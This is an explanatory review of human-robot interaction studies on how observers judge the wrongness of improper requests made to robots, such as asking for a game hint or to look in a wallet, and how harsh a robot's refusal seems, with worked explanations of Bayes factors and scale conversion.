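# Whether people want robots to refuse unethical requests, and how they judge the severity of what is asked

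## Robots that refuse, and how opinions about them are measured

Human-robot interaction is the study of how people and robots work and talk together. Some researchers in the field ask how a robot should respond when a person tells it to do something wrong, and what ordinary people think of its response. Wen, Ferraro and Matuszek (2024), in *GPT-4 as a Moral Reasoner for Robot Command Rejection*, describe a simple case in which a robot teacher is proctoring an exam and a student asks it for the answer to question 7.

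The student's request goes against a *norm*, a shared standard of what people in a given setting may, must or must not do. Handing over the answer would be a *norm violation*, and so is the request, because people also think you shouldn't ask others to break the rules. The student is the *requester*. Anyone who watches or reads about the exchange and rates it is an *observer*.

An observer can form several opinions about a request made to a robot, and these opinions can differ. *Severity* is how wrong it was to make the request (some studies call it wrongness), and *permissibility* is whether it would be acceptable for the robot to comply. The two go together in the exam case, but they differ in another scenario from Wen and colleagues, in which a pharmacist asks a robot to help dispense medication that it has already dispensed to the patient. If the pharmacist doesn't know this, the request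 is an honest mistake and hardly wrong, but the robot still should not dispense a second dose.

Whether the robot should refuse is a further matter. Someone might think the student's request quite wrong and still hold that a machine should do as people tell it, or that it should fetch a human teacher and stay out of the argument. And people who do want a *refusal*, a statement by the robot that it will not do what the requester asked, can still disagree about the wording. (Much of the research speaks of "command rejection" or "noncompliance" instead. The meaning is the same.)

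### Refusing because the act is wrong

Many refusals have nothing to do with morals. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) gives the examples of a nurse robot that cannot bring a patient a glass of water, a household robot that cannot find the ingredients for a sandwich, and a cleaning robot that leaves a spill alone because another robot is scheduled to clean that floor. Other requests are merely pointless. In *Why Robots Need to Be Able to Say "No"*, an essay that Scientific American reprinted, the roboticist Matthias Scheutz imagines a forgetful owner who tells a robot to wash clothes that have just come out of the washer.

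Refusals like these, based on inability, ought to be uncontroversial. Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021) write in *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'* that a robot that attempted tasks it lacked the ability or knowledge to do would be a poor teammate. People are uneasy about a robot that can do a task but refuses because the task is wrong, such as the robot in the exam room, which may well know the answer to question 7.

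The line between the two is not always clear. Scheutz also imagines a kitchen robot standing behind a human chef when a person tells it to lift a knife and walk forward. The person means no harm and the command sounds innocent, but carrying it out could kill the chef. Briggs and colleagues list conditions for a robot to check before it obeys. The last is permissibility, which covers harm to people and needless damage to property or to the robot itself.

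A person who refuses on ethical grounds is usually able to do what was asked but unwilling. A robot's designers, however, may have programmed it to be unable to act unethically, and Jackson, Wen and Williams (2019) observe in *Tact in Noncompliance* that willingness and ability are then hard to separate. If the robot says "I can't do that," the listener can't tell whether it has a broken arm or is following a moral rule.

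Jackson and colleagues expect robots to refuse requests on moral grounds more often as they become more capable. Robots will less often have to refuse because they are unable to do something, and each new ability would be inappropriate or harmful to use in some setting. Many of the intended settings are delicate, such as elder care, childcare, mental health treatment and the military. Other researchers have seen children abuse robots unprompted, and Jackson and colleagues think the same impulse could lead people to give malicious commands, in addition to the improper commands they give out of ignorance or curiosity. These are plausible predictions rather than a count of improper requests that people have actually made.

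### What a refusal does to the person who asked

Refusing a request can itself break a norm, because people expect politeness. A robot that responds to a minor impropriety with a tirade may lose people's goodwill, just as a rude colleague would. But it may seem to condone a flagrant violation if it responds very gently.

Nearly everyone in the field describes this using the theory of politeness that the linguists Brown and Levinson set out in 1987. Its central idea is *face*, the public self-image that people want to maintain. Positive face is a person's wish to be liked and respected and to have others approve of what they want, while negative face is the wish to act freely, without others imposing. The *face threat* of an utterance is how much it damages either kind of face. It depends on the words, the difference in power between the speakers, how well they know each other and the size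 of the imposition.

The robot in the exam room could answer, "I'd rather not give out answers while the exam is running," or it could answer, "No. That's cheating, and you ought to be ashamed of asking." Both replies threaten the student's negative face, because they get in the way of what the student wanted to do. Both also affect positive face, because they imply that the student wanted something improper. The second reply says so outright, possibly in front of the whole class. The audience matters because, as *Hidden Complexities in the Computational Modeling of Proportionality* (2022) points out, calling out a violation makes the violator look bad to others, besides looking like an attempt to control what the violator does. A reply such as "I don't have the answer key" would be just as unhelpful but would imply almost nothing about the student's character.

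How harsh a refusal is depends partly on where the robot puts the blame. Briggs and colleagues contrast two refusals. In one, the robot says it would be a bad robot if it complied, which condemns an act that has not happened yet. In the other, it tells the requester "You're a bad person" for asking, which condemns something the requester has already done.

Research on refusals between people also considers the face of the person refusing, who risks looking unkind or incompetent. Jackson and colleagues simplify this by treating robots as having no face to lose and considering only the human's.

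### Putting a request in front of people

Researchers study what people think of such exchanges by showing them examples. Wen and colleagues used short written scenarios like the exam and the pharmacy. Jackson and colleagues used pairs of videos. The first video showed a student asking a robot for a game hint or for a look in another student's wallet, and the second showed the robot's reply.

Mott, Fanganello and Williams (2024), in *What a Thing to Say!*, staged the exchange in person. Participants found a half-assembled circuit on a table, a tablet showing a clock and a score, and an empty place for an absent teammate called Sam. They played Sam's teammate, Riley, and a laptop prompted them to make improper requests of a Furhat, a conversational robot. One request was to take five minutes off the team's recorded time. Participants made the requests themselves, and the robot rebuked them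 directly. But the lines were scripted, the task was not real, and no one could be harmed, and Mott, Fanganello and Williams acknowledge that this may have made the scene less realistic.

There were only 31 participants, all from one university community. Mott, Smith and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment online in *We Don't Ask Such Things*, with 200 people who watched Riley make the requests in videos of about ten seconds. This sample was larger and more varied, but its members did not experience being told off by a robot in the room. That could matter, since earlier work cited by Jackson and colleagues suggests that people may see a robot differently in a description, in a video and face to face.

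| Study | Form of the request | Participants | Cases per person | Question about the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jackson and colleagues | Paired videos | 58, online, US | 4 | Severity and permissibility, each 0–100 |
| Mott, Fanganello and Williams | Staged, participant as requester | 31, one university | 16 | Wrongness, 1–7 |
| Mott, Smith and colleagues | Short videos | 200, online, mostly North American | 4 | Wrongness, 1–7 |
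| Wen and colleagues | Written paragraph | 100, online | 1 | Should the robot comply? |

In the three studies with a live or filmed robot, the robot never complies with the request, so participants can compare one rebuke with another but not with obedience. *When Robots Say No* (2025) adds that comparison in a written scenario about safety. A supervisor asks a robot to carry a crate stacked above its rated capacity, and participants rate a robot that lifts the crate anyway alongside one that refuses and voices worry and one that refuses and offers to fetch a dolly.

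### The scales

The 1-to-7 scale for wrongness runs from "not wrong at all" to "extremely wrong". Jackson and colleagues used continuous scales from 0 to 100, such as one for permissibility that runs from "impermissible" to "permissible". On both kinds of scale, a higher number means more of the quality being rated.

For other questions, the best answer is in the middle of the scale, so a higher number is not necessarily better. When Jackson and colleagues asked about the harshness of the robot's reply, the scale ran from "not enough" to "too much", so 50 is ideal and 80 means the reply was too harsh. In both experiments with Riley, participants rated whether the reply was more polite or more harsh than the request deserved, and the ideal rating was 4 out of 7.

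The scales have no units, so one person's 60 may be another's 40, and a person who sees only one request has nothing to compare it with. Jackson and colleagues found such ratings difficult to interpret in earlier, unpublished experiments, so they had every participant rate all four combinations of request and reply (a within-subjects design). They also varied the order so that each combination followed every other one equally often across the sample.

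People who see both a mild request and a serious one can hardly help comparing them, which may exaggerate the difference. Mott, Fanganello and Williams asked participants to treat each of the 16 exchanges as if it were the first, but it is hard to know how well anyone manages that by the sixteenth. Wen and colleagues avoided the problem with a between-subjects design, giving each person one scenario. With 100 people and eight scenarios, only 12 or 13 people saw each one.

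### How to read a Bayes factor

These studies mostly report their statistics as Bayes factors. A *Bayes factor* is how many times more likely the data are under one hypothesis than under another.

Suppose ten observers each decide which of two requests is worse, A or B, and eight of them pick A. One hypothesis is that people see no difference, so that each observer picks A with probability 0.5. The rival hypothesis is that each picks A with probability 0.8. There are 45 ways to choose which eight observers pick A, so the probability of exactly this result is

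- under the rival hypothesis, 45 × 0.8⁸ × 0.2² ≈ 0.302
- under "no difference", 45 × 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.044

Dividing the first by the second gives a Bayes factor of about 6.9 in favor of a difference. A value of exactly 1 would favor neither hypothesis. If only seven observers had picked A, the Bayes factor would have been 1.7, so with ten people, a single changed vote takes the evidence from fairly good to almost nothing. If five had picked A, it would have been 0.11, which is decent evidence that people see no difference, favoring that hypothesis by about 9 to 1.

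In both experiments with Riley, a Bayes factor between 0.333 and 3 counts as inconclusive. Jackson and colleagues attach verbal labels to the values, following Jarosz and Wiley's *What Are the Odds?* (2014). These labels can make a small difference look large. In their paper, a Bayes factor of 2.96 is labeled "anecdotal" evidence and one of 3.056 "substantial".

A Bayes factor of 6.9 does not mean that the odds are 6.9 to 1 that people see a difference. For that you need to know how plausible the hypothesis was beforehand. van Doorn, van den Bergh and colleagues (2020), in *The JASP guidelines for conducting and reporting a Bayesian analysis*, give the rule:

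prior odds × Bayes factor = posterior odds

If you began with odds of 1 to 10 that there was a difference, the evidence from the ten observers would raise them to 0.69 to 1, so "no difference" would still be more likely. Researchers get this wrong fairly often. Wong et al. (2022) examined 73 psychology publications and surveyed 108 researchers, and listed this confusion among the most worrying they found. Tendeiro et al. (2024), in *Diagnosing the Misuse of the Bayes Factor in Applied Research*, reviewed 167 articles and again found signs of misconceptions. Jackson and colleagues describe one statistical model as 6.6 times more likely than the next best "given our data", which is true only if the two models were equally plausible to begin with.

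An effect can have a large Bayes factor and still be small. Mott, Smith and colleagues report a Bayes factor of about 513 for the claim that the kind of request affects how natural the robot's reply seems, but the average ratings for their four kinds of request all lay between 4.44 and 4.93 on the 7-point scale. Readers can judge the size of an effect from the averages and, where a study gives one, the 95% credible interval. This is the range that contains the true value with 95% probability if the statistical model and its starting assumptions are right.

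## How people rated a request for a hint and a request to look in a wallet

Jackson and colleagues used both requests, asking for a game hint and asking to look in a wallet, in one experiment on how a robot should word a refusal. They needed one request that people would find mildly wrong and another they would find seriously wrong, so they had participants rate the requests as well as the replies. As far as they knew, nobody had studied these questions before.

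### The scene

Participants first watched a one-minute video of Pepper, a humanoid robot about 1.2 meters tall. Two students walk in, greet it and mention that they don't know how to play Battleship, a game in which each player hides ships on a grid and guesses squares to find the other's. Pepper explains the rules and the students play one turn. Jackson and colleagues chose Battleship because a robot can explain it easily and because its hidden information gives players several ways to ask for something improper.

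In the next video, which lasts half a minute, one student gets a phone call and leaves the room. In one version, the remaining student then asks the robot, "Hey Pepper, can you give me a hint about how to win this game?" In the other, the student asks whether a wallet belongs to the absent player and adds, "Can you check to see if there's any money in it?" Jackson and colleagues chose requests that viewers would believe Pepper could carry out, because viewers might otherwise have thought the robot refused out of inability.

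Pepper declines in one of two ways. The gentler reply is a question, such as "Are you sure that you should be asking me to look in her wallet?", which conveys disapproval without stating it. The harsher reply is a rebuke: "You shouldn't ask me to look in her wallet. It's wrong!" Every participant watched all four pairings of request and reply. After each one, they rated how severe the request was, how permissible it would be to comply, and the robot itself, including how harsh and likeable it seemed.

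Jackson and colleagues recruited 60 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and paid them $1.01 each. They dropped two people who, at the end, failed to pick out the robot they had seen from pictures of four robots. That left 35 men and 23 women, aged 21 to 61. Most knew little about robots or AI, and participants rated their experience at 2.5 on average on a scale from 1 to 7.

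### Ratings without a reply

Jackson and colleagues had already tested the two requests in unpublished pilot experiments, where people watched the student make a request and rated it without seeing the robot respond. They rated the wallet request much more severe and much less permissible than the hint request. They rated the hint request moderately severe, and their ratings of its permissibility were spread roughly evenly across the whole scale.

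An even spread of ratings shows disagreement, not mild approval, even though its average is near the middle. Suppose 100 people rate the hint from 0 to 100 and their answers spread evenly. About 20 answer below 20, meaning that the robot should pretty clearly not give the hint, and about 20 answer above 80, meaning that giving it is more or less fine. The average is 50. If another 100 people all answer between 45 and 55, their average may also be 50, but they agree that giving the hint is borderline.

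Individuals disagree much more when ratings are spread evenly from 0 to 100 than when everyone answers between 45 and 55. In the first group, two people picked at random differ by 33 points on average, and a quarter of such pairs differ by more than 50. In the second, no two people can differ by more than 10. The standard deviation, a common measure of spread, is about 29 points for the first group and about 3 for the second.

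If people mildly approved of the hint, a designer could have the robot give it and expect few complaints. Because the ratings are evenly spread, about one person in five will feel strongly that the robot did the wrong thing, whether it gives the hint or refuses.

People may have disagreed so much about the hint in a board game because the request is vague. Pepper is there to teach, and telling a beginner to aim next to a square that was a hit is part of teaching. But the student waits until the opponent has left the room, and a robot standing by the table might be able to see where the opponent's ships are. Viewers who imagined a tip about strategy were therefore rating a different act from viewers who imagined the robot revealing a ship's location.

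Some of the spread may also come from the scale, which has no units and people may use differently. But this is unlikely to explain all of it, because the same vagueness should have affected ratings of the request to look in the wallet, and people still rated that request much lower.

The middling severity rating for the hint request is harder to interpret because Jackson and colleagues describe how the permissibility ratings were distributed but not how the severity ratings were. Most people may have found the request somewhat wrong, or some may have found it quite wrong while others saw nothing wrong with it.

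### Ratings after a refusal

Participants in the main experiment ranked the requests in the same order. They judged the request to look in the wallet clearly more severe than the request for a hint, and much less permissible for Pepper to carry out. Jackson and colleagues show the average ratings in a graph without the exact values, but they have since put the data online.

They also report that participants saw both requests as violations of some severity and neither as completely permissible to follow. This is no surprise for the wallet, but for the hint the finding is weaker than it sounds, because zero is the bottom of the severity scale and the average can only be zero if everyone answers zero. If 50 of the 58 participants saw nothing wrong with asking for a hint and the other eight rated its severity at 40, the average would be 5.5, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 9. The average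 would be reliably above zero even though most participants saw no violation. An average above zero therefore doesn't establish that more than a handful of people objected to the hint, though the middling severity in the pilots suggests that they did.

To find out what each rating depended on, Jackson and colleagues compared five statistical models of it. Each number below is a Bayes factor that compares a model with the simplest one, in which neither the request nor the reply affects the rating.

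| What the rating depends on | Severity | Permissibility |
|---|---|---|
| Neither request nor reply | 1 | 1 |
| The robot's reply | 0.142 | 0.161 |
| The student's request | 7.20 × 10²⁴ | 1.08 × 10¹⁸ |
| Both | 1.09 × 10²⁴ | 2.10 × 10¹⁷ |
| Both, and the effect of the reply differs between requests | 2.16 × 10²³ | 4.61 × 10¹⁶ |

For both ratings, the best model is the one in which only the request matters, and the runner-up is the model with both request and reply. The request-only model beats the runner-up by a factor of 6.6 for severity (7.20 divided by 1.09) and just over 5 for permissibility. The runner-up has a lower Bayes factor because it allows for many possible effects of the reply, and so gives less probability to the result that occurred, which was little or no effect. This is true even though it could fit the ratings at least as well by setting the effect of the reply to nearly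 zero.

Jackson and colleagues write that their analysis "decisively" favors the model in which only the request matters. This runs together two claims that have very different support. The evidence that the request matters is overwhelming, with Bayes factors of 10¹⁸ and more. The evidence that the reply does *not* matter is the 6.6 and the 5, and elsewhere in the same paper they call Bayes factors of 7.2 and 7.6 merely "substantial". If all five models were equally plausible at the start, the probability of the request-only model for severity would be

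7.20 / (7.20 + 1.09 + 0.216) ≈ 0.85

The remaining two models are too improbable to affect the sum. The same calculation for permissibility gives about 0.81. So there would still be a 15% chance that the robot's reply affects how severe people find the request, and a 19% chance that it affects how permissible they find compliance.

Jackson and colleagues had expected the reply to have no effect on severity. They had also expected people to find compliance less permissible after a rebuke than after a question, but this did not happen. They attribute this to neither reply suggesting that Pepper might go along with the request. This would fit with other studies in which a robot's words did affect permissibility, such as *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (2020), where one robot asked which of two cash boxes it should steal.

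### Wrong to ask, wrong to do

Severity and permissibility are separate judgments, as the case of the pharmacist and the second dose showed, even though the more severe request in this experiment was also the less permissible one. Briggs and colleagues also distinguish between making a request and complying with it. They say that before a robot answers, it has to work out how much blame it would deserve for carrying out the request and how much the person deserves for making it.

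A robot should sometimes refuse a request even though the wrong involved is trivial. Suppose the student had asked Pepper whether a particular square on the opponent's board was empty. Nothing is at stake in a practice game between beginners, and few people would think badly of the student for trying. But Pepper is teaching both players, and an impartial teacher shouldn't reveal one player's board to the other, however little it matters.

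Small changes to the wallet story can separately change how we judge the request and whether we think the robot should comply. "Can you look inside that wallet?" sounds like prying. But if someone finds the wallet on a pavement and wants to know whose it is, the request is considerate and the robot ought to help. Now suppose the wallet is back in the room with the Battleship game, and a visitor comes in who wrongly believes that somebody has lost it. The visitor's request is just as innocent, but Pepper knows that the owner is outside on the phone, so it should tell the visitor whose wallet it is without looking inside.

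The opposite combination is also possible. The person who finds the wallet on the pavement may ask the robot to look inside because they hope to keep the cash. That request is wrong, but the robot may still be right to look for a name, provided it then returns the wallet to its owner and not to the person who asked.

Permissibility also depends on how the robot would carry out the request, which the wording may not specify. In an example from Briggs and colleagues, a contractor asks for one more plank for the floor, and the robot rips a board off the neighbor's fence. The request itself is unobjectionable, and fetching a plank from the contractor's own pile would have been fine. People rating whether it is permissible to comply first have to guess what complying would involve, which is perhaps why they disagreed about the hint.

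Some evidence suggests that people also separate these judgements outside robotics. Researchers in moral psychology have often treated words like "wrong" and "permissible" as interchangeable. Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal (2017) tested this assumption with 660 participants in *It's not right but it's permitted*. *Within your rights* (2024) reports four experiments, with 1,438 participants, in which people judged some behaviors to be both morally wrong and permissible. Participants' views on individual rights predicted only whether they called an act permissible, while their assessments of character predicted only whether they called it wrong.

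In that research, people judged the same behavior in two different ways. With a robot, another reason the judgments could differ is that the student makes the request but the robot would do the looking. If the finding about character also applies here, ratings of severity should depend on what the request suggests about the student, such as whether the student is a thief or merely curious. It's less clear how the finding about rights would apply, because a person can be within their rights to behave callously, but few people would say this of a machine acting on someone else's behalf.

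Jackson and colleagues' data can't show whether participants distinguished severity from permissibility. With only two requests, the two ratings can move in the same direction or in opposite directions, and there is no third request that could break the pattern. They also analyzed each rating separately, which can't reveal whether the people who found the hint most severe also most wanted the robot not to give it. In the doctoral thesis *Agency and Influence*, which reprints the experiment, Jackson (2022) explains that a joint analysis might have been appropriate but that no readily available software could do one in the Bayesian framework.

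### The limits of two requests

Jackson and colleagues intended the hint and the wallet to differ in severity, but they also differ in the issues they raise, which are fairness in a game for the hint and privacy, and possibly theft, for the wallet. The student asks only for a look, but it's hard to think of an innocent reason for wanting to know whether there is money in someone else's wallet, so participants may well have expected a theft and rated that instead.

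Two of the researchers behind the experiment later acknowledged part of this problem in a paper with Briggs and Scheutz. They describe the hint as a small violation of a weak norm and the wallet as a large violation of a strong norm, so the two requests differ in both the importance of the norm and how badly the requester breaks it. They point out that rigging the game would be a larger violation of the norm against cheating, while taking one of somebody's fries would be a smaller violation of the norm against stealing. An experiment that used all four kinds of request could show which of the two differences people respond to.

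The Bayes factors leave no real doubt that these participants judged the two requests differently. They are much weaker evidence about mild and severe requests in general, because the study used only one of each. A larger sample of participants wouldn't fix this. The ratings might have looked quite different if Jackson and colleagues had chosen a less ambiguous mild request, such as asking Pepper to let the student take two turns in a row.

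Another limitation is that Pepper objected every time, so everyone in the main experiment rated a request just after hearing a robot call it improper. That could make even an innocent request look like a violation, especially since participants then had to rate how severe the violation was. The pilots avoided this problem because participants saw no reply, but Jackson and colleagues only outline the pilot results and don't compare them statistically with the main ratings. The experiment also compared only two kinds of criticism, so its finding that the reply made no difference may not hold for other replies. A video in which Pepper said "Sure, try the top left corner" would have tested whether objecting at all affects the ratings.

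*When Robots Say No* included a robot that complied with requests in ten written scenarios about safety. On a 7-point scale, participants rated their trust in it at 2.84 on average, compared with 6.11 for a robot that refused out of concern for people and 6.20 for one that refused and proposed a safer alternative. But all ten requests were clearly dangerous, unlike the request for a hint, where people disagree about whether the robot has any reason to refuse.

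The sample of 58 is big enough to detect a large difference like the one between the hint and the wallet, but a small effect of the robot's wording would be easy to miss. The averages for two other survey questions are uncertain by six or seven points in either direction. Participants rated the balance of power between the student and Pepper, where 50 meant that they were equals, and the 95% credible interval for the average was 52.4 to 64.9. They also rated how close the two were, from 0 (strangers) to 100 (close friends or family), and the interval was 40.4 to 54.6. Comparing each person's ratings of the same request after different replies is more precise, but probably not precise enough to rule out a shift of two or three points.

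Those answers also show that participants saw the student and the robot as near equals who knew each other fairly well, with the student slightly in charge. The survey didn't cover the relationship between the two students, which is probably more important for the wallet request, since asking whether your sister has any cash on her is different from asking about someone you met that morning.

All the participants were Americans who do paid tasks online. Jackson and colleagues note that Mechanical Turk reaches a broader cross-section of the US population than the usual samples of university students, but is still biased. Briggs and colleagues add that cultures differ in which norms they hold and how much weight they give them. We therefore can't use the even split over a hint among Americans to predict what people would say in a country that takes cheating at games more or less seriously.

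Jackson took part in a larger follow-up in 2020, which used the same two requests with 118 participants in the United States and a smaller robot, the Nao. It examined how the gender of the robot, the requester and the observer affects reactions to a refusal. Participants rated the robot's likeability, harshness, directness and politeness, but not the severity of the request or the permissibility of complying with it. They rated the robot as harsher when it refused to give a hint than when it refused to look in the wallet, as one would expect if they thought the hint less serious. But this evidence is indirect, and direct ratings of the two requests come only from the 58 people in the original experiment and the unpublished pilots.

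## What makes a request more or less severe

The hint and wallet requests differ in so many ways that we can't tell from the ratings which difference people cared about. Two later experiments used more requests and varied them deliberately. In one, a person asks a robot for four different things while a teammate is away. In the other, every request involves doing something to a sleeping person with a cup, and the researchers change what is in the cup.

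### Four requests while a teammate is out of the room

In the story that Mott and colleagues told their participants, Sam, Riley and the Furhat robot are assembling a circuit for pay. The robot explains each step, keeps track of time and accuracy, and at the end gives the two humans the paycodes they need to collect their money. After a difficult fourth step, with the clock paused, Sam goes to the restroom. The participant, playing Riley, then asks the robot to do one of these things:

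- tamper with Sam's paycode or reveal it ("Hey Robot, give me Sam's paycode while he's gone!")
- help Riley cheat by altering the team's results, for instance by taking five minutes off the time
- agree with a disparaging remark about Sam, such as that he is unqualified for the task
- join in a harmless prank, such as pretending not to recognize Sam when he comes back

The researchers expected people to find these requests less and less wrong in the order listed. Tampering and cheating have material consequences, and the researchers class both as explicitly prohibited. Disparaging Sam or playing a prank on him only breaches social etiquette and can hurt only his feelings. Within each pair, they meant one request to have worse consequences than the other, and Sam might even enjoy the prank. They wrote four versions of each request so that the results wouldn't depend on a single wording.

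The 31 participants, whose average age was about 24, made each request four times, once for each of the robot's four replies, and rated how wrong the request was each time. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average ratings were 5.86 for the paycode, 5.18 for cheating, 5.10 for disparaging Sam and 3.78 for the prank. The Bayes factor for a difference among the four requests is about 4 × 10¹², which is extremely strong evidence that the ratings depended on the request.

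The expected order held except in the middle, where cheating and disparagement tied. The Bayes factor for a difference between those two is 0.141, which favors no difference by about 7 to 1. For every other pair of requests, it is above 350.

Mott and colleagues point out that participants rated the requests with material consequences as more wrong, on average, than the ones that could only hurt feelings. The average is 5.52 for the first two requests on the list and 4.44 for the other two. But that gap of 1.08 is smaller than the 1.32 between disparaging Sam and playing a prank on him, both of which affect only his feelings. A fairly serious insult also tied with a fairly serious case of cheating. How badly a request could hurt someone seems to matter at least as much as whether it could cost them money.

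The tie is also odd because cheating doesn't hurt Sam. A faster time would make his team look better, and the people being cheated, presumably whoever set the task and is paying for it, never appear in the story. So participants were comparing rule-breaking that has no visible victim with an insult to a particular person, which breaks no formal rule. They may have rated the two the same for different reasons.

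The paycode request, which was rated worst, threatens Sam's money, breaks a rule and invades his privacy, so its rating doesn't show how much each contributed. The effect of explicit prohibition is especially hard to assess because both of the prohibited requests also have material consequences. Separating the two would require a forbidden act that has no material consequences. For example, the researchers could have told the team at the start not to discuss each other's abilities and then had Riley disparage Sam anyway. It also isn't clear that participants thought of the acts as explicitly prohibited, since the introduction they heard included no rule against changing the clock or sharing a paycode.

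That introduction told participants that Sam's absence gave Riley a chance to ask something potentially inappropriate or unethical. Those who were then prompted to suggest a prank may have looked for something wrong with it, so the prank's 3.78 is probably a little high. The paycode request's average is probably a little low. It is the highest average, but the request also has the largest standard deviation, 1.7 compared with 1.47 to 1.57 for the others. Some participants may have pictured Riley collecting the code as a favor to Sam.

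### A cup and a sleeping person

None of the four requests involves physical harm. *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully* (Hanson, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) uses requests that do. Its videos show a Nao robot standing between two people. One of them, Gabbie, is asleep, and the other tells the robot to take a cup and push it onto her, drop it on her or throw it at her. The cup is empty, full of water or full of hot coffee. Combining the three actions with the three kinds of cup gives nine requests.

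The researchers recruited Americans through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and kept 97 of them for the analysis. Each person saw three of the nine requests, arranged so that everyone saw each kind of cup once and each action once. They rated the wrongness of a request before they heard any of the robot's replies to it. (The researchers were mainly interested in which reasons people wanted the robot to give, and used these ratings to check that the requests came across as intended.)

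On a scale from 1 to 7, the average wrongness rating was 4.73 for the empty cup, 5.38 for the water and 6.55 for the hot coffee. The Bayes factor for an effect of the cup's contents was about 2 × 10¹¹.

The coffee request gets a much higher severity rating than the water request, even though the same person gives the same kind of order about the same victim. The obvious explanation is that coffee can burn the victim. Because so little else changes, this comparison is the best evidence in either experiment that a particular feature makes a request more severe.

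The step from the empty cup to the water is harder to interpret. When the robot in the videos explains what would be wrong with each act, it calls the empty cup rude, the water distressing and the coffee harmful. These wrongs differ in kind as well as degree. An empty cup would hardly injure Gabbie, yet the request's average rating is still above 4, the midpoint of the scale. Participants must have objected to something besides injury, perhaps the disrespect or the fact that she is asleep.

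Participants also disagreed widely about the milder requests. Answers spread evenly over the seven-point scale would have a standard deviation of 2. The standard deviation was 1.98 for the empty cup and 1.95 for the water, so some participants must have seen little wrong with dousing a sleeping person, perhaps because they took it for horseplay between friends. For the coffee it was only 1.16. Part of that drop is unavoidable because the average, 6.55, was so close to the top of the scale, but few people seem able to imagine hot coffee as a joke.

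### When the robot would probably fail

The three actions were chosen to vary how hard the request was for the robot. Before the videos began, the researchers told participants that pushing would be somewhat challenging for the Nao, picking something up very difficult, and throwing nearly impossible. Participants ranked the robot's capability in the same order, rating it 4.23 for pushing, 3.08 for dropping and 2.02 for throwing on a scale from 1 (not capable) to 7 (totally capable).

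Difficulty did not affect how wrong people thought the request was. The Bayes factor for an effect is 0.104, which means the data are nearly 10 times as likely if there is no effect.

If people judged a request by the harm it was likely to cause, they should have judged the request to throw coffee less severely, since a robot that can't throw coffee is unlikely to scald anyone on purpose. They may instead have judged the requester by what he or she wanted to happen. We blame a person who shoots at someone and misses, and a requester who wants coffee thrown at Gabbie has the same aim whether or not the robot can throw it. Or participants, who knew about the robot's limits from the researchers, may not have assumed that the requester knew too.

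Another explanation is that two opposing effects could have cancelled out. Throwing a cup at someone is more violent than pushing it onto them, which should make it seem worse, but its small chance of success should make it seem less bad. Hanson and colleagues changed violence and difficulty together, so their data can't rule this out. They could have changed difficulty alone by using a robot with one strong arm and one weak arm.

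### A victim who can't object

The victim is absent or asleep for every request in these experiments. Sam is out of the room, Gabbie is asleep, and the owner of the wallet has left to take a phone call. This probably makes the requests worse, because the victim can't object or defend themselves, and a requester who waits for that moment seems to know that the request is improper. But the experiments can't show how much it matters because they never vary it.

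The target's presence might not always make a request more severe. Sam will be more embarrassed if Riley calls him unqualified to his face than if he never hears about it, though saying it behind his back is more disloyal. A prank on someone who is awake and can retaliate is probably more acceptable than one on someone asleep, and an order to throw an empty cup at a friend across the table may not count as a violation. Researchers could test this by repeating the same four requests with Sam sitting in his chair, but viewers might then expect Sam, not the robot, to answer.

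### Putting the ratings on one scale

Both experiments used a scale from 1 to 7, and it is tempting to combine their results into a single ranking. To put them alongside ratings from 0 to 100, a designer would first have to convert them. Because the scale starts at 1, the conversion subtracts 1 and divides by 6, the distance from one end to the other:

converted rating = 100 × (rating − 1) / 6

For the paycode request, this gives 100 × (5.86 − 1) / 6 = 81. Dividing by 7 instead is a mistake that matters for mild requests. It would put the prank at 54 instead of the correct 46, moving it into the upper half of the scale even though participants' average rating of 3.78 is below the midpoint of the 1–7 scale.

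| Request | Robot | Average (1–7) | Converted (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot coffee onto a sleeping person | Nao | 6.55 | 92 |
| Tampering with a teammate's paycode | Furhat | 5.86 | 81 |
| Water onto a sleeping person | Nao | 5.38 | 73 |
| Cheating on the team's results | Furhat | 5.18 | 70 |
| Disparaging a teammate | Furhat | 5.10 | 68 |
| Empty cup onto a sleeping person | Nao | 4.73 | 62 |
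| Prank on a teammate | Furhat | 3.78 | 46 |

Converting the two groups' ratings to the same scale doesn't ensure that both groups used the scale in the same way. So although pouring water on a sleeping person scored as slightly worse than cheating, and disparaging a colleague scored as worse than hitting one with an empty cup, we can't conclude that the first act in each pair is worse.

The groups also differed. The people who rated the Nao requests came from across the United States rather than from one university, and were about 13 years older on average. Even if the groups had been alike, the smaller gaps could be due to chance. The average for the water is only three points above the average for cheating on the converted scale, and it is uncertain by about six points in either direction.

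The two groups also had different requests to compare. Someone who gives the empty cup a 3 after rating hot coffee might have given it a 5 after rating a harmless prank. Those ratings convert to 33 and 67, even though the person's opinion of the empty cup hasn't changed. Hanson and colleagues could reduce the influence of earlier requests by using only each person's first rating, but that would leave about 32 people for each kind of cup.

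The two experiments also worded their scales differently. A 7 meant "extremely wrong" in the experiment with Furhat and "very wrong" in the experiment with the Nao. Someone who thinks a request is very wrong but not extremely wrong would choose 7 on the Nao scale, which converts to 100, but might choose 6 on the Furhat scale, which converts to 83. This could account for a gap of 17 points, which is larger than the gap between the water and the empty cup.

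The circumstances differed too. Only the Furhat participants had made the requests themselves, which might make them more lenient toward a request or more uncomfortable about it. They also gave their rating after the robot had replied.

I still think hot coffee is probably worse than the prank, since these problems couldn't plausibly explain the whole 46-point gap, but that ordering was obvious without an experiment. A ranking would be useful for the close cases, but it would require the same people to rate all seven requests.

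### Wrongness, permissibility and blame

Ratings of wrongness and permissibility don't measure blame, which is how much fault people assign to someone for what they did. *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, 2021) explains that people can decide what is permissible before anyone acts, but usually assign blame afterwards, when they consider whether the act was intentional, whether the agent could have prevented it and what its reasons were. Suppose the requester tells the Nao that the cup is empty, and the robot drops it on Gabbie and scalds her. People would mostly blame the requester for the scald, even though the robot shouldn't have dropped anything on her.

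In *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015) asked 316 people for all three judgments in two online experiments. They used a version of the trolley problem, in which an agent can save several people by sacrificing one. Participants generally thought it permissible for a human to make the sacrifice, but blamed the human more for making it than for doing nothing. People can therefore blame someone for an act they consider permissible, so ratings of permissibility and blame can't substitute for each other.

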